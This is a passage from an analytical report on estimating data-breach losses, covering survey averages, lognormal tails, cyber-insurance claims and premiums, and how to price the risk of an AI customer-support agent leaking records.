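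IBM sells security software and services, and its page for the 2026 report links to its products beside the findings. This commercial interest matters more for the report's comparisons than for its headline average. IBM reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organizations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security than at those that used none. The two groups probably differ in many other ways, so a company should not budget for a $1.93 million saving from buying such tools. Breaches that took more than 200 days to contain cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for faster ones. Large, complicated breaches take longer to contain and would cost more anyway, yet SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed.

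### Why the average moves

IBM's average breach cost was $4.88 million in the 2024 report, $4.44 million in 2025 and $4.99 million in 2026. Each report covers a different set of organizations, so the 9% fall and the 12% rise may partly reflect who was sampled, although they were reported as changes in the cost of breaches. Ponemon reduces this effect, but doesn't eliminate it, by matching organizations to earlier participants by industry, headcount, location and size of breach.

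American breaches cost $11.5 million on average in the 2026 report, and American organizations made up 11% of the 2025 sample. If that share held in 2026, replacing a dozen foreign organizations with American ones would raise the global average by about $150,000.

Exchange rates have a larger effect on the average. IBM converts costs into dollars at the rate on a single day, 1 March for the 2025 edition. If every other currency then gained 10% against the dollar, the average would rise by roughly $330,000 without any company paying more in its own currency. That is 60% of the latest increase. The dollar did fall against the euro during 2025.

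The averages for single industries and countries are even less reliable because they come from small samples. The healthcare average fell 10.5% in 2026, to $6.64 million, but only 2% of the 2025 sample, about twelve organizations, were in healthcare. With so few, replacing one hospital with another whose breach cost $9 million less would produce nearly the whole fall. The Benelux average, which IBM (2026) calculated from 34 organizations, rose 16% to $7.37 million.

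Outsiders could once test such year-to-year changes, because Ponemon's American figures for 2013 and 2014 were available breach by breach. Ponemon had reported that the cost per record rose from $188 to $201, but Jay Jacobs's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach* (Data Driven Security, 2014) found no statistically significant difference between the two years.

The later samples are about ten times as large. Based on the spread in Jacobs's data, two random samples of 600 organizations would usually differ by about $200,000, or somewhat more if they covered many countries. The recent changes of $440,000 and $550,000 are probably too big to be due to chance alone, but some combination of changes in currencies, participants and real costs could explain them.

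### Cost per record

Ponemon's cost per record is the total loss from all breaches in the sample divided by the total number of records they exposed. The figure is tempting for budgeting because a company knows how many customers it has. With the 2014 data, the company would estimate its loss by multiplying the number of records by $201.

Jacobs tested how well this rule reproduced the losses the organizations had reported. It explained 13% of the variation in losses between breaches in 2013 and 2% in 2014. For comparison, he calculated that a person's height explains about 25% of the variation in weight.

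He then tried two alternatives. The first was a straight line, with a fixed cost of about $2.6 million plus $105 for each record. The second was a logarithmic model:

loss = e^(7.68 + 0.76 × ln(records))

Under this formula, a breach with ten times as many records costs about 5.7 times as much. The table shows the cost under each rule for three sizes of breach.

| Records exposed | $201 a record | Straight line | Logarithmic |
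|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2.0 million | $3.7 million | $2.3 million |
| 100,000 | $20.1 million | $13.1 million | $13.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | $201 million | $108 million | $77 million |

The logarithmic model does slightly better. It explains 51% of the variation in the logarithm of the losses, which is not comparable with the 13% because the scales differ. In dollars, the average error per breach was $2.7 million for the flat rate, $2.6 million for the straight line and $2.4 million for the logarithmic model, when the average breach in the data cost $5.6 million. The logarithmic model predicts the typical loss for a given number of records. The average loss would be about 15% higher, because losses above the prediction tend to be further from it than losses below it.

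All three rules fail badly outside the range of the data. For the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, which affected 70 million people, the flat rate gives $14 billion and the logarithmic model gives $1.9 billion. CISA added up the reported costs and got $292 million. It also found only a weak relationship between size and cost among twelve very large incidents. A breach of 47,000 people's data cost Sony Pictures $43 million, while a breach of a billion accounts cost Yahoo $16 million. IBM warns against using its cost per record for breaches of millions of records.

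The same problem explains a public dispute in 2015, when Ponemon put the cost of a breach at $154 a record and Verizon, using 191 insurance claims, put it at 58 cents. In CIO's *Ponemon* (2015), Larry Ponemon replied that claims miss part of the cost because companies rarely have enough insurance. That may be true, but it can hardly account for a 265-fold difference. A few breaches with many millions of records are enough to push the cost per record close to zero.

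The number of records still matters when the company decides how much data the support agent can reach. The earlier example assumed that restricting access would cut the cost of a breach from $4 million to $400,000. Under the logarithmic model, that would require cutting the number of records about 21-fold. Under the straight-line model, no reduction would be enough, because the fixed cost alone is $2.6 million. Ponemon's studies leave out very small breaches, so they cannot show which model is right.

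### What public records contain

In 2016, Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation published the best-known challenge to breach cost estimates in the millions. He used incident data that the firm Advisen collected from breach notices, court cases, company filings and other public documents. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), the typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. By comparison, CISA estimates that American shops lose between 1.4% and 1.9% of sales to theft and paperwork errors.

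Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. The Gordon–Loeb formula leads to the same conclusion for the company with the support agent and a $200,000 loss.

Romanosky started from about 12,000 incidents, but only 921 of them had a known cost, according to CISA's review. Of those, 602 were data breaches, with a median cost of $170,000 and an average cost of $5.87 million. Schneier's conclusion follows from the median but not from the average, which is higher than IBM's latest average.

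The other eleven thousand incidents have no recorded cost, and nobody knows how they differ from those that do. Expensive breaches are more likely to end up in court or in company filings, which would make the known costs higher than those of a typical breach. The filings also leave out staff time and customers who quietly left, so they would understate what each breach cost.

The same database, now owned by Zywave, is the main source for Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), the newest edition of the IRIS series. The database now holds more than 150,000 incidents, though most still have no recorded loss. Among incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a recorded loss, the median loss was $603,000, the average was $14 million, and one in twenty cost at least $32 million, all in 2024 dollars. CISA sponsored the study. Cyentia Institute calls its figures conservative because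 public records mostly capture direct costs, such as incident response and legal settlements.

The headline finding of the 2025 edition is that the typical loss rose fifteen-fold, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. The $2.9 million is the end of a trend line, and the median of the losses recorded for 2024 was $950,000. Cyentia also analysed 2024 incidents that the company Feedly had gathered from news coverage, and their median was $28.5 million. The publication therefore contains four "typical" costs, from $603,000 to $28.5 million. The news figure is the easiest to discount, because reporters seldom write about a $50,000 breach.

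Cyentia also estimates that a typical firm had a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident in the following year. This estimate is deliberately high because it counts only organizations that already appear in the incident database. The 5% assumed for the support agent therefore looks pessimistic, since it is more than half of a whole company's estimated risk from all causes.

### How both figures can be true

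Losses from breaches are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small and a few are so large that they dominate the average. A common way to describe them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow the familiar bell curve. The width of that curve, σ, controls how far the average is above the median:

average = median × e^(σ²/2)

The average of $5 million is 25 times the median of $200,000, so σ = √(2 × ln 25), or about 2.5. Cyentia's latest figures give a similar σ, 2.5 from an average that is 23 times the median and 2.4 from the 95th percentile. The table lists what such a distribution implies.

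| Breaches | Cost of the cheapest in the group | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive 10% | $5.2 million | 90% |
| Most expensive 5% | $13 million | 81% |
| Most expensive 1% | $73 million | 58% |
| Most expensive 0.1% | $508 million | 29% |

The cheaper half of breaches accounts for less than 1% of total losses, and nine in ten breaches cost less than the average. A security manager who has seen several breaches that each cost a few hundred thousand dollars may reasonably think the published averages are absurdly high, while a manager at a company that lost $500 million may think they are far too low.

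The largest losses are the hardest to count. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined 103 of the largest incidents since 2015. Their median cost was $47 million, and Cybersecurity Dive lists five companies that lost more than $1 billion. CISA's list of large incidents, published the same year, has much lower figures for three of those companies, with $164 million for Equifax, $310 million for Merck and $20 million for Experian. These figures come from sources dated 2016 to 2018, probably before much of the cost was known. Estimates of the largest losses may therefore change several-fold over a few years, which would also change the average.

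Even with perfect accounting, the average cost would vary widely between samples. For the distribution in the table, the standard error of an average taken from 602 breaches is about $5.1 million, as large as the average itself. Breaches from the top 0.1% contribute 29% of the true average, yet 55% of random samples of 602 would contain none of them. Most samples would therefore underestimate the average, and a few would greatly overestimate it. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average would take about 62,000 breaches with known costs.

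The most expensive of the 602 breaches in Romanosky's data cost $572 million. Leaving it out lowers the average from $5.87 million to $4.93 million, a bigger difference than either of the recent yearly changes in IBM's average.

IBM's average is steadier because Ponemon leaves out the very large breaches that would make it jump. The American losses that Jacobs analysed have a σ of about 0.75, so a typical breach among them cost roughly three-quarters of the average rather than a twenty-fifth. Ponemon's sample is a different population, made up of medium-sized breaches at organizations willing to be interviewed, and its average is close to Romanosky's mostly by accident.

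### Which figure a budget needs

The Gordon–Loeb model needs the average loss from a breach, because expected loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by that average. Using the median instead would understate the expected loss by a factor of 25. With a 5% yearly chance of a breach, the $5 million average gives an expected loss of $250,000, and the best amount to spend on the example agent is $40,000. The $200,000 median gives an expected loss of $10,000, and the best amount to spend is zero.

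The median instead indicates what the company will probably pay if a breach happens, which is useful for deciding how much cash to keep ready or what deductible to accept.

This argument for the average has a limit, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If losses follow the distribution in the table and the company has $5 million of capital, it would bear about $1 million of the average loss itself. The other $4 million falls on customers, lenders and insurers, and still counts among the external costs of a breach. A company that counts only its own losses would spend about $12,600 a year on securing the agent.

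The same arithmetic strengthens the case for limiting the agent's access. Suppose the company restricts the agent so that no breach can cost more than $5 million. Nine out of ten breaches would cost the same as before, but the average cost would fall by 80% because the restriction caps the most expensive ones. Looking only at the typical breach would therefore miss this benefit.

### Two governments that avoided the average

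CISA compared the main loss databases to find figures that US agencies could use in cost-benefit analysis. In the American data, the averages ranged from $394,000 to $19.9 million and the medians from $56,000 to nearly $1.7 million. To check the databases, CISA's economists collected the costs of large and small incidents themselves, mostly from press reports and official statements, and found they were similar to those in the databases. They gave more weight to the median than to the average because extreme values strongly affect the average.

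Using the median is sensible for describing an incident but hard to defend in cost-benefit analysis. A government that suffers a thousand incidents a year pays a thousand times the average cost. An unstable average is a reason to use a wide range of values for it. Substituting the median leaves out most of the cost.

KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), written for the UK government, estimated that a significant attack costs a British business £194,729 on average. The figure is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* losses. For a lognormal distribution, it equals the median. KPMG chose it because the ordinary average overstates what most attacks cost.

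The figure also rests mainly on American incidents, because KPMG took the costs from Cyentia's 2022 edition and converted them into pounds. The British government has its own Cyber Security Breaches Survey, but KPMG judged that it probably misses the most damaging attacks and that many respondents do not track their costs. The model also has some odd results, such as a higher cost per attack for a small firm (£236,832) than for a medium-sized one (£216,818).

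KPMG then combined the average with the share of firms attacked to get a national total of £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. Calculating a total requires the ordinary average rather than the geometric mean, so the method should give too low an answer. But switching averages would not fix it. In Cyentia's newer data the ordinary average is 30 times the geometric mean, and applying that ratio would raise the British total to about £440 billion, or 15% of GDP, which is not believable. The more likely problem is that American incidents with publicly recorded losses are much worse than the typical British attack, which KPMG counts as significant once it costs £500. KPMG describes its results as indicative only, which is a fair description.

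### Are cyber losses unusual?

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), published in 2021, Woods and Böhme reviewed empirical studies of the harm that cyber incidents cause. They concluded that neither typical nor extreme losses are exceptional, though this does not mean they are small. Other business risks, such as fraud and faulty products, also cause mostly modest losses and a few disasters, and companies already have ways of budgeting for them.

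They also found that the stock market's reactions to cyber incidents had become less damaging over time. CISA's review similarly reports that share prices often fall after a breach is announced and later recover. It adds that the long-term studies follow only a handful of large companies, usually without a comparison group, and cannot easily separate the effect of the breach from the company's other problems. Adding the fall in a company's share price to the other costs of a breach would count some costs twice, because much of the fall is investors' estimate of those same costs.

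Not all of this evidence is solid. WIFO's *Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021) records that Böhme said in a seminar on the work that studies disagree about the harm and that omitted variables and biased samples cast doubt on many results. Woods and Böhme warn that simple comparisons can even make security spending look harmful, because companies that attract more attacks tend to spend more on security and also suffer more breaches. IBM's comparisons between companies with and without particular tools have the same weakness, although there it makes the tools look better.

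### A loss figure for the support agent

The most useful adjustment the public data allow is for company size. Cyentia gives the median and the 95th percentile of losses for companies in four revenue bands. If losses within each band are lognormal, those two figures determine the average.

| Company's yearly revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | $2.5 million |
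| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million | $3.4 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | $18 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266 million | $150 million |

The $4 million assumed for the support agent is therefore reasonable for a company with a few hundred million dollars of revenue, especially as public records leave out some indirect costs. It is probably much too low for a company ten times larger. The median loss hardly changes between the two largest bands, but the implied average rises about eightfold, because nearly all the difference between big and very big companies is in their rare, very large losses.

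These figures cover every kind of incident, including ransomware. For system intrusions alone, in which attackers get past access controls, the median loss in Cyentia's 2024 trend is $1.3 million and the 90th percentile is $7.4 million. The same calculation gives an average of $3.3 million, again close to the assumed loss.

But the calculation gives a nonsensical average of $58 million for accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders, where the median loss is $6,900 and the 90th percentile is $1.6 million. The lognormal curve clearly does not fit those incidents, and nobody can be sure how well it fits the largest losses in the other groups.

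If an AI agent emails customer records to an attacker, an analyst could classify the breach as either an intrusion or an accidental disclosure, because the attacker didn't break a password and the company's own software sent the data. The choice would change the typical loss almost 200-fold.

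## What cyber insurance data show

An insurer knows exactly what it paid for a leak by an AI agent, even if it put the leak in the wrong category. It also has a reason to estimate losses carefully, because if it underestimates them, it sets its prices too low and loses money. People who estimate their losses for a breach-cost survey face no penalty for guessing badly. Insurers also know how many companies they cover, so they can calculate how often losses happen. A database of known breaches can't supply that figure, because nobody knows how many companies had no breach.

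### What a premium reveals

The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. If a company pays $10,000 a year for cover and its insurer expects a 60% loss ratio, the insurer expects to pay an average of about $6,000 a year in claims for each company like this one. The other $4,000 covers staff, brokers, reserves and profit.

An insurer's expected payout is only the covered part of a company's expected loss. A company with a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 breach has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If its policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $300,000 limit, the insurer would pay $300,000 after a breach, so the expected payout is $6,000 a year. Premiums also leave out harm that no policy covers, such as customers who quietly leave.

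Insurers' records describe only the companies that buy cover. Insurers ask about security before they sell a policy, so badly protected companies may never appear in them, but companies that expect trouble have more reason to buy. These effects bias the records in opposite directions, and outsiders can't tell which is stronger.

Competition also affects premiums. If rivals force the insurer to cut its premium to $8,000 while the risk stays the same, its loss ratio will rise to 75%. An outsider who still assumes a 60% loss ratio would infer that the expected covered loss had fallen to $4,800. Competition may be lowering US premiums in this way now. Security Magazine, citing the rating agency AM Best, reports that US cyber premiums fell to $9.14 billion while claims rose by 40%. Even without price competition, premiums lag behind the cost of claims, as the insurer Chubb (2026) acknowledges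 in its *2026 Cyber Claims Report*.

### Losses inferred from price filings

Many American insurers must file their pricing formulas with state regulators, and anyone can read them. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) uses 26 of these filings from California to infer how much insurers expected their customers to lose.

A typical formula multiplies a base rate by a series of factors. In one filing, the base rate for a retailer with $50 million of revenue is $5,225. Choosing a $25,000 deductible multiplies it by 0.95, and a $1 million limit leaves it unchanged, so the price is $4,964. Doubling the limit to $2 million adds $655.

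The insurer pays toward the second million of coverage only if a loss exceeds the first million. If it expects to pay $655 in claims on that extra layer, it must put the chance of such a loss at roughly $655 divided by $1 million, or 0.07%. The same calculation works for every step in the deductible or the limit.

| Layer of loss (approximate) | Price of covering it | Implied yearly chance that a loss reaches it |
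|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $25,000 | $261 | 1.7% |
| $25,000 to $50,000 | $314 | 1.3% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | $366 | 0.7% |
| $100,000 to $1.1 million | $4,285 | 0.4% |
| $1 million to $2 million | $655 | 0.07% |
| $2 million to $3 million | $561 | 0.06% |

Woods and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with 6,828 combinations of price, limit and deductible for the same imaginary retailer. For each filing they tried six families of loss curve, using a search program that repeatedly adjusted each curve's parameters to bring the payouts it implied closer to the filed prices. No family fitted every insurer. The gamma distribution was the best overall, but it still missed the filed prices by 22% on average. They then averaged the best curve from each of the 26 filings, as Francis Galton had averaged fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox.

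The averaged curve gives the retailer a 2.3% yearly chance of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000 a year. That expected loss is hard to believe when the 26 base premiums for liability cover averaged $7,211. Prices contain no information about losses above the highest limit on sale, so the curves extrapolate there. More than half of the $428,000 comes from losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, which a retailer with $50 million of revenue could not pay. The curve fitted to a single filing accounts for nearly all of that portion. Woods and colleagues point this out and suggest that readers may prefer to drop that filing or cap the largest losses.

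The middle of the curve, from $100,000 to $10 million, is more useful because the filed prices cover much of it. Losses in this range contribute about $24,000 a year to the expected loss. Even this figure is probably too high, because the method treats the whole premium as expected payout. At a 60% loss ratio, the $24,000 falls to about $14,000 and the 2.3% to 1.4%.

These figures come from only 26 filings, the newest from 2018, and underwriters can adjust the filed price for each customer. Still, the method estimates losses for a company of a given size and industry, which the breach-cost surveys do poorly.

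### What insurers pay out

The largest recent collection of claims is NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), which covers 10,402 claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024. NetDiligence, which sells cyber-risk services to insurers, invited 67 organizations to contribute to the latest round, and 16 did. Companies with less than $2 billion of revenue made 98% of the claims, and their incidents cost $264,000 on average. Larger companies made only 239 claims, but their incidents averaged $10.3 million and account for 51% of the $4.8 billion total.

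The typical claim is probably far below the average, since only 4% of the smaller companies' claims reached $1 million. A few very large claims can also shift the average. A year earlier, the smaller companies' average was $59,000 lower, at $205,000. At least $22,000 of that rise came from two claims above $100 million, a size that NetDiligence left out of the earlier average but now includes again.

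These figures are far lower than the survey averages. In *Cyber Risk* (2019), the actuary Hillebrandt compared earlier editions and found that NetDiligence's averages were below $1 million when Ponemon's for the United States were about $7 million. Unlike Ponemon's survey, the claims data include very small incidents and omit the costs of lost customers and staff time. NetDiligence calls its costs lower bounds, partly because 11% of the claims were still open.

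Insurance payouts covered 69% of incident costs for the smaller companies and 27% for the larger ones. NetDiligence gives 32% for all companies together, but the combined share should be about 48%, because each group accounts for about half the total cost. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis studied 5,500 claims and found insurance adequate for more than 95% of average data breach losses. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, cites a study in which 92% of notified losses fell within the cover.

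The figures differ largely because they measure different things. The 92% is a share of notifications, and an insurer can accept a claim and still pay only a quarter of the loss, because the deductible and the limit apply. Willis compares cover with an average loss, which limits handle well. NetDiligence adds up dollars, so its result depends heavily on a few very large incidents that far exceeded their limits. A company estimating how much risk it still bears after buying insurance needs the dollar figure.

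NetDiligence collects data on claims but not policies, so it can't calculate how often claims happen, but individual insurers can. Coalition, which insures more than 100,000 mostly smaller businesses in five countries, had a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025 and an average claim of $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Multiplying the two gives about $1,800 a year per policyholder. Resilience, which insures mid-sized and large companies, provides similar figures in its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026). The table shows the same calculation by company size.

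| Insurer and period | Yearly revenue of the companies | Claims per 100 policies | Average claim | Expected claims cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, 2025 | Less than $25 million | 1.2 | $77,000 | $930 |
| Coalition, 2025 | More than $100 million | 5.7 | $268,000 | $15,300 |
| Chubb, US, 2025 | $1 billion or more | 9 to 15 (range for 2022–25) | $4.4 million | $400,000 to $670,000 |
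| Resilience, first half of 2026 | $2 billion on average | 1.6 with a loss | $470,000 | $7,300 |

Chubb's claim frequencies for smaller American companies agree well with Coalition's. Chubb had 1.1 to 1.4 claims per 100 policies for companies with less than $100 million of revenue, and 5 to 6 for those between $100 million and $1 billion. For large companies, the insurers' figures disagree. Chubb's average claim for these companies doubled in one year, from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Resilience received 45.9 claims per 100 policies, but only 3.4% of them had produced a loss. Resilience had no business-interruption claims in the period, and some recent claims will probably still produce losses. The same calculation for the first half of 2024 gives $26,400 per policy. For large companies, one insurer's results over six months are weak evidence about average losses.

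### How far the frequencies disagree

Expected loss also depends on the chance that a company has an incident, and published estimates of that chance vary even more than estimates of cost.

| Source | What counts as an incident | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | An insurance claim | 1.5% a year |
| Woods and colleagues | A liability loss of $100,000 to $10 million at a retailer with $50 million of revenue | 2.3% a year |
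| Cyentia Institute | At least one significant incident | 9.3% a year |
| RSM survey, cited by NetDiligence | A data breach that a mid-sized American company reported in a survey | 18% in the past year |
| Israeli government survey | A cyber incident at a company without four basic precautions | 69% |

Most of this spread probably comes from differing definitions. A company can report a phishing incident to a survey without telling its insurer, especially if the cost is below the deductible. Claims data also include events that have little to do with attacks. Lawsuits over the tracking of website visitors and other data collection made up 16.7% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026. Chubb finds that larger European companies claim much less often than American ones, and attributes this mainly to the lack of litigation in Europe.

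A budget therefore has to use a frequency and a cost that describe the same events. Multiplying the 18% survey rate by IBM's $4.99 million average gives an expected loss of about $900,000 a year. Multiplying Coalition's claims rate by its average claim gives $1,800. The companies differ in size, but much of the 500-fold gap arises because the first calculation multiplies the rate of broadly defined incidents by the cost of serious ones.

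The support agent's figures have this fault. Its 5% yearly chance of a breach is close to the 5.7% yearly rate at which Coalition's larger customers make claims of any kind, including email fraud. Those claims cost $268,000 on average, but the example assumes a $4 million breach. At Coalition's claim rate and average cost, the company would expect to lose $15,300 a year, and the Gordon–Loeb formula with the same controls would give a budget of about $2,400 instead of $34,700. Tripling the expected loss to allow for lost customers and losses above the policy limit raises the budget only to about $11,400.

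This is another sign that 5% is too high for one agent, though $4 million could still be right as the cost of a serious breach.

### Do the records show which controls work?

Insurers ask applicants about their security and later see who claims, so they can compare claims between companies with and without a particular control. This comparison can badly misjudge how well the control prevents losses, because the companies that attract the most attacks also tend to buy the most security. Woods and Böhme separate these influences with a causal model in which a company's losses depend on the threat it faces, its exposure and its security. None of these can be observed directly, so researchers rely on indicators such as spending or how promptly a company installs updates.

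Simply comparing companies that use a security control with those that don't can be misleading. Suppose a control halves the chance of a breach for every company that uses it, and that 80 of 100 banks, which attackers prefer to target, use it, compared with 20 of 100 small workshops.

| Group | Breach rate with the control | Breach rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 banks | 10% (80 companies) | 20% (20 companies) |
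| 100 workshops | 1% (20 companies) | 2% (80 companies) |
| All 200 companies | 8.2% | 5.6% |

An analyst who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the control raises risk by almost half. Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics produce the same kind of spurious result for software updates. Once studies account for threat and exposure, security explains much of who gets breached, especially when they use several indicators of it. A single questionnaire answer is a poor indicator. Chuck Norton, an adviser at Resilience, says every client understands that it needs multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but few know what share of their most powerful accounts use it.

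Bias can also make a control look more effective than it is. A company that does one security task well probably does others well, so some of the benefit attributed to any single control may come from the others.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022) used the Israeli survey in the table to estimate that four basic precautions cut the probability of an incident from 69% to 21%. In later work, the same researchers addressed the bias with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many precautions a company takes but should not otherwise affect its risk. They based it on questions about a government cybersecurity directive and again found that controls reduce the chance of a breach. This is stronger evidence than a plain comparison, though it depends on the directive having no other link to risk.

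The broker Marsh McLennan used insurance records more directly. According to StrategicRISK's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective*, the broker's analysts matched companies' answers to hundreds of security questions with their claims and gave each control a "signal strength" based on its correlation with fewer incidents. Hardening came first, with a score of 5.58. It means enforcing secure settings across all of a company's systems, for instance by automatically restoring a setting that someone has changed. Limits on powerful accounts came next in the list.

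The scores are correlations, so they can't establish the impact of each control, although StrategicRISK presents them that way. Attractive targets would tend to lower a control's score, and good management would tend to raise it. The ranking is a reasonable clue about where to look first. The score of 5.58 can't be used in the Gordon–Loeb formula as a measure of effectiveness, because it doesn't measure how much risk a given amount of money removes.

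Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed academic studies and industry papers together, because no authority collects the evidence and ranks controls. Attack surface management, which means finding and closing the systems that a company exposes to attackers, consistently ranked first, and patch cadence, which is how quickly a company installs security updates, ranked second. Simple comparisons can make installing updates look harmful, so its high rank in the review is a good reason to distrust those comparisons.

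### What carries over to agents

Of the insurance data, the cost of responding to a leak applies best to AI agents. Lawyers, investigators and notification letters cost much the same whether a criminal stole the records or an AI support agent sent them out. Among the smaller companies in NetDiligence's data, these services cost $152,000 on average in the incidents that needed them. In one large case Chubb describes, attackers failed to encrypt a small or mid-sized company's computer but stole health information and Social Security numbers for more than 4 million people. Chubb reimbursed $4.7 million, including $2.4 million for notifying people and $1.2 million for credit monitoring. That is a little over $1 a person, far below the surveys' cost per record, though it excludes any business the company lost.

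The averages for whole companies apply less well to a leaking agent, because they include losses it wouldn't cause. Among NetDiligence's smaller companies, ransomware incidents averaged $631,000 and accounted for about two-thirds of the total cost. Many involved weeks of stopped work, which a leak by a support agent would not. Coalition's ransomware, email and payment-fraud claims make up 79% of its total. Its published averages imply that the remaining claims, which would include a plain data leak, cost roughly $70,000 each on average.

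Some of the ranking of controls probably applies to agents too. An agent's attack surface includes every tool it can use and every inbox, web page and document through which a stranger's text can reach it. Limits on powerful accounts correspond closely to limits on an agent's authority. Patching helps with the plug-ins and servers around the agent, but companies can't install an update that removes prompt injection. None of the studies tested these controls on agents.

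In the first half of 2026, 85.3% of Resilience's losses traced back to a person who believed a false message or request, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Resilience recommends remedies including calling the supposed sender on a known number and requiring two people to approve a payment. Both work even when the deception is perfect, because they don't depend on the deceived person spotting it. The equivalent for the support agent is to send order details only to the address on file for that order.

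The claim frequencies don't carry over to AI agents. Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection or the misuse of agents in that half-year, but it doesn't publish how many of its customers were running agents, or with what access. It also isn't possible to infer from the price of an ordinary cyber policy how likely one widely used model is to fail at many companies at once. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), compares that kind of event to a bet on drawing an amber marble from an urn when nobody knows how many of the marbles are amber.

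## Pricing agent losses without a claims history

Insurers can't yet use past claims to price a leak by the support agent. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that nobody has a history of closed claims (those an insurer has finished paying) for AI agents. An insurer that sells cover anyway has to base its price on something else, and a company that treats the premium as evidence of its own risk should know what the price is based on.

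### What an actuary needs

Actuaries set premiums from past losses on comparable exposures. An exposure is the unit an insurer charges for, such as one car for one year. With thousands of similar cars, an insurer can predict next year's accidents fairly well. One support agent for one year is a poor unit, because one company's agent may only look up delivery dates while another's can issue refunds and open every customer's record.

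The actuary also needs to count losses to estimate how often they occur. A count of n independent claims is typically off by about 1/√n of its value, so measuring the frequency to within 10% takes about 100 claims. That means following 2,000 comparable agents for a year if the 5% annual rate assumed for the support agent is right, or 20,000 if the rate is 0.5%. Measuring the average cost to the same accuracy would take about 62,000 breaches if losses are as heavy-tailed as those in public breach records. The agents also change during the count, and a claims rate for one model may not apply to the next.

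Finally, losses have to be mostly independent, so that ordinary years for most policyholders pay for a bad year at one of them.

Leung and colleagues use a fuller list of six conditions, condensed from one that Berliner published in 1982. Losses should be random, possible to assess, and independent of each other. The largest possible loss should be limited, the premium should suit both insurer and policyholder, and policyholders should not cause losses on purpose. Agent losses fit several of these conditions poorly, but the lack of data and the lack of independence make pricing hardest.

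The first buyers may also be riskier than the typical company. In a Geneva Association survey, companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already had serious incidents with it, tended to be more interested in insurance than others. Early claims would then overstate the typical company's risk, and a price based on them would deter safer companies.

### What the public record contains

Without claims, an insurer could turn to public records of AI going wrong. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Romanosky and Robinson, September 2026) examined two of these records. According to Hinton's summary, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), 599 of 713 public incidents involving generative AI (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their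 models.

Neither figure covers data theft from a company's agent. A deepfake usually harms the person it imitates or the people it fools, and the training suits are against companies that build models rather than those that use them. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies deploying AI hardly appear in the data so far.

That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. Even if all the incidents were thefts through agents, an insurer could not calculate a loss frequency without knowing how many agents were running. RAND also cautions that the confirmation of incidents is incomplete. Thefts are probably among the most likely to be missing, because thieves usually try to avoid notice, while people who make deepfakes need them to be seen.

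The record is no better for estimating severity. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement as the largest in history. Averaged over 249 lawsuits, that settlement alone comes to about $6 million per lawsuit, more than the cost assumed for a breach of the support agent, but a company that only uses a model could hardly face such a claim.

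Insurers' claims files include some AI losses that aren't labelled as such. Allianz Commercial warns that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses fall under cyber, directors' and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). Some would be difficult to classify even with effort because, as EconoFact points out, it can be hard to prove whether AI helped carry out a cyberattack.

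Cyber insurance began with the same lack of data, and cover became easier to get as incidents accumulated. EconoFact draws this parallel but expects past harms to be a weak guide to future AI losses, because the technology is more complex and changes faster. That seems right for how often losses occur, but less so for the cost of responding to a leak.

### Pricing an agent from its logs

Xu and colleagues propose pricing agent losses from what agents do, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. A program can score the danger in an agent's trace, which is the log of its tool calls and messages, without waiting for a claim. The unit of exposure is an episode, which is one task that one customer gives an agent, together with the trace, the assets at risk and the policy terms.

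Episodes are comparable only if the agent has a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues therefore consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable by this method. They prove that pricing from traces is sure to beat a single flat price once the number of past episodes passes a threshold. The threshold rises in proportion to the number of features in the score and, if the gain from using traces stays the same, with the fourth power of the largest possible loss. Tight permissions protect the company, and they also reduce the number of features and the largest possible loss, so pricing its agent this way takes fewer past episodes.

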